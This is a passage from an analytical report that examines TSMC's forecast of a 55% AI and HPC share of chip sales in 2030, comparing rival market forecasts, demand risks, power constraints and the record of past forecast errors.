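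The lower end of the estimate, 63%, is more believable. Gartner gives AI data centres only 36.5% of 2026 sales, so PCs, ordinary servers and other computing would still have to make up more than a quarter of all chip sales. That is a large share, but high memory prices make it possible. If the estimate is roughly right, TSMC's 55% forecast implies that computing will lose share between 2026 and 2030. AI and HPC sales would have to fall by 41% to 51% from their 2026 level to reach $675 billion.

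### Other forecasts

TSMC hasn't raised its total since April, and by December it was the lowest of the main forecasts for 2030.

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | 2026 market | 2027 market | 2030 market | AI's share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | April | over $1 trillion | not given | over $1.5 trillion | 55% (AI and HPC) |
| Gartner | August | $1,555 billion | $1,940 billion | not given | over 53% (AI data centres) |
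| SEMI | August | over $1.5 trillion | not given | over $2 trillion | not given |
| DIGITIMES | December | over $1.6 trillion | $2.1 trillion | not given | not given |
| WSTS | December | $1,803 billion | $2,599 billion | not given | not given |

Only Gartner's forecast includes a split that can be compared with TSMC's. If the market stayed at Gartner's 2027 level, 53% of it would be worth $1.03 trillion, $200 billion more than TSMC expects for AI data centres, PCs, consoles and ordinary servers combined.

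SEMI represents the companies that supply chip factories, so it has reasons to be optimistic. Its senior research director, Tseng, said in August that sales could "absolutely" pass $2 trillion by 2030, but that this boom differs from past recoveries, when demand for consumer electronics lifted most of the industry. This time growth is concentrated in expensive, technically difficult products, while PC and phone shipments remain under pressure. SEMI doesn't publish a breakdown of its total, but that description fits the higher AI shares in the first table better than a proportional rise across all segments.

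Forecasts for 2027 differ almost as much as those for 2030. DIGITIMES and WSTS both published theirs on 1 December, and they are about $500 billion apart. 聯合新聞網's *研調估2027半導體產值破2兆美元 台積電市占衝71.3%* (2026) gives DIGITIMES's memory forecast as $1.29 trillion, against WSTS's $1.53 trillion, so memory explains about half of the gap. DIGITIMES has also brought its own forecast forward since July, when Huang (2026), in *AI supercycle could drive semiconductor market beyond US$2 trillion by 2030*, gave the end of the decade as the date for a $2 trillion market, which DIGITIMES now expects in 2027.

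If WSTS's 2027 forecast is right, the market would have to shrink by 42% by 2030 to total exactly $1.5 trillion. It shrank by 12% in 2019 and 8% in 2023.

### How TSMC judges what customers tell it

TSMC has to plan for 2030 earlier than almost anyone who buys its chips. Wei said in July that it takes more than five years to develop a technology and product, prepare the factories and reach high-volume production. He gave a range of five to seven years for the A14 node.

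TSMC asks its customers how many chips they will need, asks the cloud companies that buy from those customers, and compares the answers with its own estimate of the whole market. It doesn't just add up the requests, partly because, as Wei put it in LSEG's transcript, it is a chief executive's job to be aggressive. Customers' forecasts can also overlap, even when they are made in good faith. If a cloud company plans to buy a million accelerators and three chip designers each expect to win half of the order, together they will ask TSMC for 1.5 million.

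TSMC can catch this sort of overlap a year or two ahead by checking data-centre buildings and racks. These checks are much less useful for 2030, since most of the data centres that will need chips that year don't exist yet. For the later years TSMC relies on judgement, which Wei admitted "might not be correct".

An analyst then asked whether chips would still be scarce at the end of 2027. Wei said he expected very strong demand until probably 2029 or 2030, but was "not very sure" whether there would be a dip in between. The timing of a dip matters because the forecast is for a single year. A slump in 2028 could be over by 2030 and leave the mix much as TSMC expects, but a slump in 2030 could push AI and HPC below half of the mix, even if their sales recovered the year after.

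### Whether the money lasts

Cloud companies pay for their AI chips with cash from older businesses, borrowing, and what they earn from AI. The free cash flow of the four largest has fallen by 70% in a year. DIGITIMES's chairman said in December that investors were re-examining the returns on AI investment. Zavier Wong, a market analyst at the trading platform eToro, warned in October that chipmakers would quickly notice if the biggest buyers slowed their buying, whether because of funding costs or because AI companies developed new models more slowly (The Straits Times).

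The four companies' 2026 budgets include an estimated $330–420 billion for chips. The $150 billion shortfall that would end AI and HPC's majority is 36–45% of that spending. If TSMC based its $825 billion forecast on these companies continuing to buy at about their 2026 level, a cut of roughly two fifths would end the majority, provided nobody else bought more.

Some chip companies also invest in, or lend to, the firms that use their chips. A seller that does this is partly paying for its own sales, so those sales are weaker evidence of demand. Asked about the practice in July, Wei said TSMC had no such arrangements so far. That protects TSMC's cash, but its orders still depend on customers that have these arrangements.

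Many buyers have signed contracts, which is the main reply to these worries. SK hynix, one of the largest memory makers, has long-term agreements with 14 customers for at least half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, UA.News reports. SanDisk has sold about two thirds of its flash shipments for financial year 2028, under agreements worth at least $93.9 billion, and Kioxia has allocated all of its 2027 capacity. According to Báo Mới's *Thị trường chip toàn cầu* (2026), many in the industry think such deals, mainly for GPUs and memory, keep the market stable.

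Supply contracts make a collapse in 2027 less likely, but they provide very little evidence about 2030. The ones described here end in 2028, and a supplier may have to renegotiate with a customer that runs short of cash.

A slower pace of AI development is a separate risk. Báo Mới cites a call by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow work on the most advanced systems because of the threat of cyberattacks. A slowdown would mostly affect demand for the chips used to train new models. Zhang expects running models to contribute far more growth than training by 2030, so the forecast depends less on training each year. A pause could still reduce chip demand if users were waiting for better models before using AI more.

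### Power, permits and buildings

In August, TSMC's head of business development for HPC said the company expected the world to add 30–40 gigawatts of AI infrastructure a year over the next few years, up from about 5–6 in the past. This would be a single rise to a much higher yearly level, although 聯合新聞網's *台積電：AI算力需求每年增五倍* (2026) presents it as fivefold growth every year.

Bernstein's estimate for a data centre full of Vera Rubin racks implies about $26–27 billion of chips per gigawatt. At that rate, the 30–40 gigawatts TSMC expects would need roughly $780 billion to $1.1 trillion of chips a year. Even without PCs, that nearly equals or exceeds TSMC's whole forecast for AI and HPC. The two figures can be reconciled only if chips per gigawatt get cheaper, construction falls behind TSMC's expectation, or the market forecast is too low.

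By the same estimate, the $150 billion shortfall equals the value of the chips in 5–6 gigawatts of data center capacity. So if builders completed 25 gigawatts in 2030 instead of the 31 implied by TSMC's forecast, AI and HPC would make up about half the market.

Builders could well miss by that much, because a data centre needs a grid connection and a permit as well as chips, and chip factories compete with it for electricity. 聯合新聞網's *SEMI總裁：台灣是AI重鎮 2030半導體營收衝2兆美元* (2026) reports that SEMI's chief executive, Ajit Manocha, warned that about 70 chip factories under construction, together with the data centres, would put heavy pressure on energy supplies. Taiwan's president assured him that the island would have no power problems until at least 2035. In the United States, the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections has made stricter rules for data centres more likely, according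 to Báo Mới.

A power shortage limits how many gigawatts data centers can draw, but TSMC's forecast is in dollars. An operator that can't get more electricity has a strong reason to replace old accelerators with newer, more expensive ones that do more work per watt. Delays also tend to postpone purchases rather than cancel them, although a purchase postponed from 2030 to 2031 wouldn't count toward the 2030 forecast.

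Better use of existing chips could also reduce purchases. TSMC said in an August talk that utilisation of AI accelerators was below 40%, because moving data can take up 60% of a system's activity. If faster connections doubled utilisation, operators could get the same computing from half as many accelerators, but they would probably want more computing instead. In the same talk, TSMC said the amount of text and other data that AI models process for users had grown nearly 500-fold since 2022, a period in which computing became much cheaper.

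### Falling share prices and TSMC's own interest

On 3 November, SIA reported that September chip sales were up 146.8% from a year earlier. Two days later, the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks the shares of large chip companies, fell 12.25%. The order of these events doesn't establish a connection, as EconoTimes notes in *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026).

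Share prices depend on the profits investors expect over many years, so they can fall while sales are still rising. Samsung's shares fell in October after it forecast that profit would rise more than eightfold, because investors had hoped for more. The November fall is evidence that investors became less sure about the years after 2027, which matter most for the 2030 mix. It could also reduce sales if it made it harder for companies to fund data centres by selling shares or borrowing. WSTS raised its forecasts less than four weeks later, but its members are chip companies, and their view of 2027 relies on orders they already hold.

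TSMC gains if its customers believe the forecast. After it repeated the figures in Shanghai, people in the chip industry told Chinese media that the meeting had strengthened faith in AI and would help dispel talk of a bubble, according to 信報財經新聞. But TSMC also pays for its own factories and will be left with unused ones if the demand doesn't appear. In July it raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. It also announced another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing its planned total there to $265 billion, though Wei said the schedule would depend on the market. This spending is better evidence of what the company believes than a slide shown to customers, but it can't show that the belief is correct.

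### Which way earlier forecasts missed

It is too early to score TSMC's segment forecasts, which are all for 2030. But its 2023 and 2024 forecasts put HPC at $400 billion, and the segment probably reached that in 2025 or early 2026. The whole market also reached the $1 trillion TSMC forecast about four years early. Smartphone chips, however, are still short of the $300 billion in the 2023 forecast, even with memory at four times its old price, and car chips have lost ground since TSMC first forecast $150 billion for them.

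Forecasts for nearer dates can be checked.

| Forecast | Predicted | Result or latest estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSTS, spring 2024, for 2024 | $611 billion | $631 billion | 3% too low |
| WSTS, December 2025, for 2025 | $772 billion | $796 billion | 3% too low |
| WSTS, December 2025, for 2026 | $975 billion | $1,803 billion | 46% too low |
| WSTS, June 2026, for 2026 | $1,511 billion | $1,803 billion | 16% too low |
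| IDC, December 2025, for phone shipments in 2026 | down 0.9% | down 14% | too high |
| TSMC, January 2023, for its own sales in 2023 | slight growth in US dollars | down 4.5% in New Taiwan dollars | too high |

The 2024 forecast was close overall but less accurate about the mix. WSTS (2024) expected sales of logic chips to grow 10.7% that year, but they grew 20.8%. Its forecast of 76.8% growth in memory sales was nearly right. For 2026, the main error was in memory, but the December 2025 forecast for logic was also about 16% too low.

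TSMC has also underestimated its sales growth for 2026. It raised its forecast from over 30% to slightly above 40% in July (권, 2026, *TSMC "AI 수요 갈수록 강해져"…올해 투자 95조원으로 늘려*) and to 44% in October (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*).

Since 2024, forecasters have mostly underestimated demand for computing and memory chips and overestimated demand for phone and car chips. These errors are related because AI servers took memory that phone makers needed. Gartner expects high memory prices to destroy or delay demand outside AI into 2028, according to Network World's *AI is turning the semiconductor market into a $1.6 trillion industry* (2026). If the same errors continue, AI and HPC will have more than a 55% share in 2030.

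Nearly all of these checks, however, come from a boom, when a cautious forecaster is bound to guess too low. The table's only case from a chip market downturn is 2023, when TSMC relied on its customers' forecasts and got even the direction wrong.
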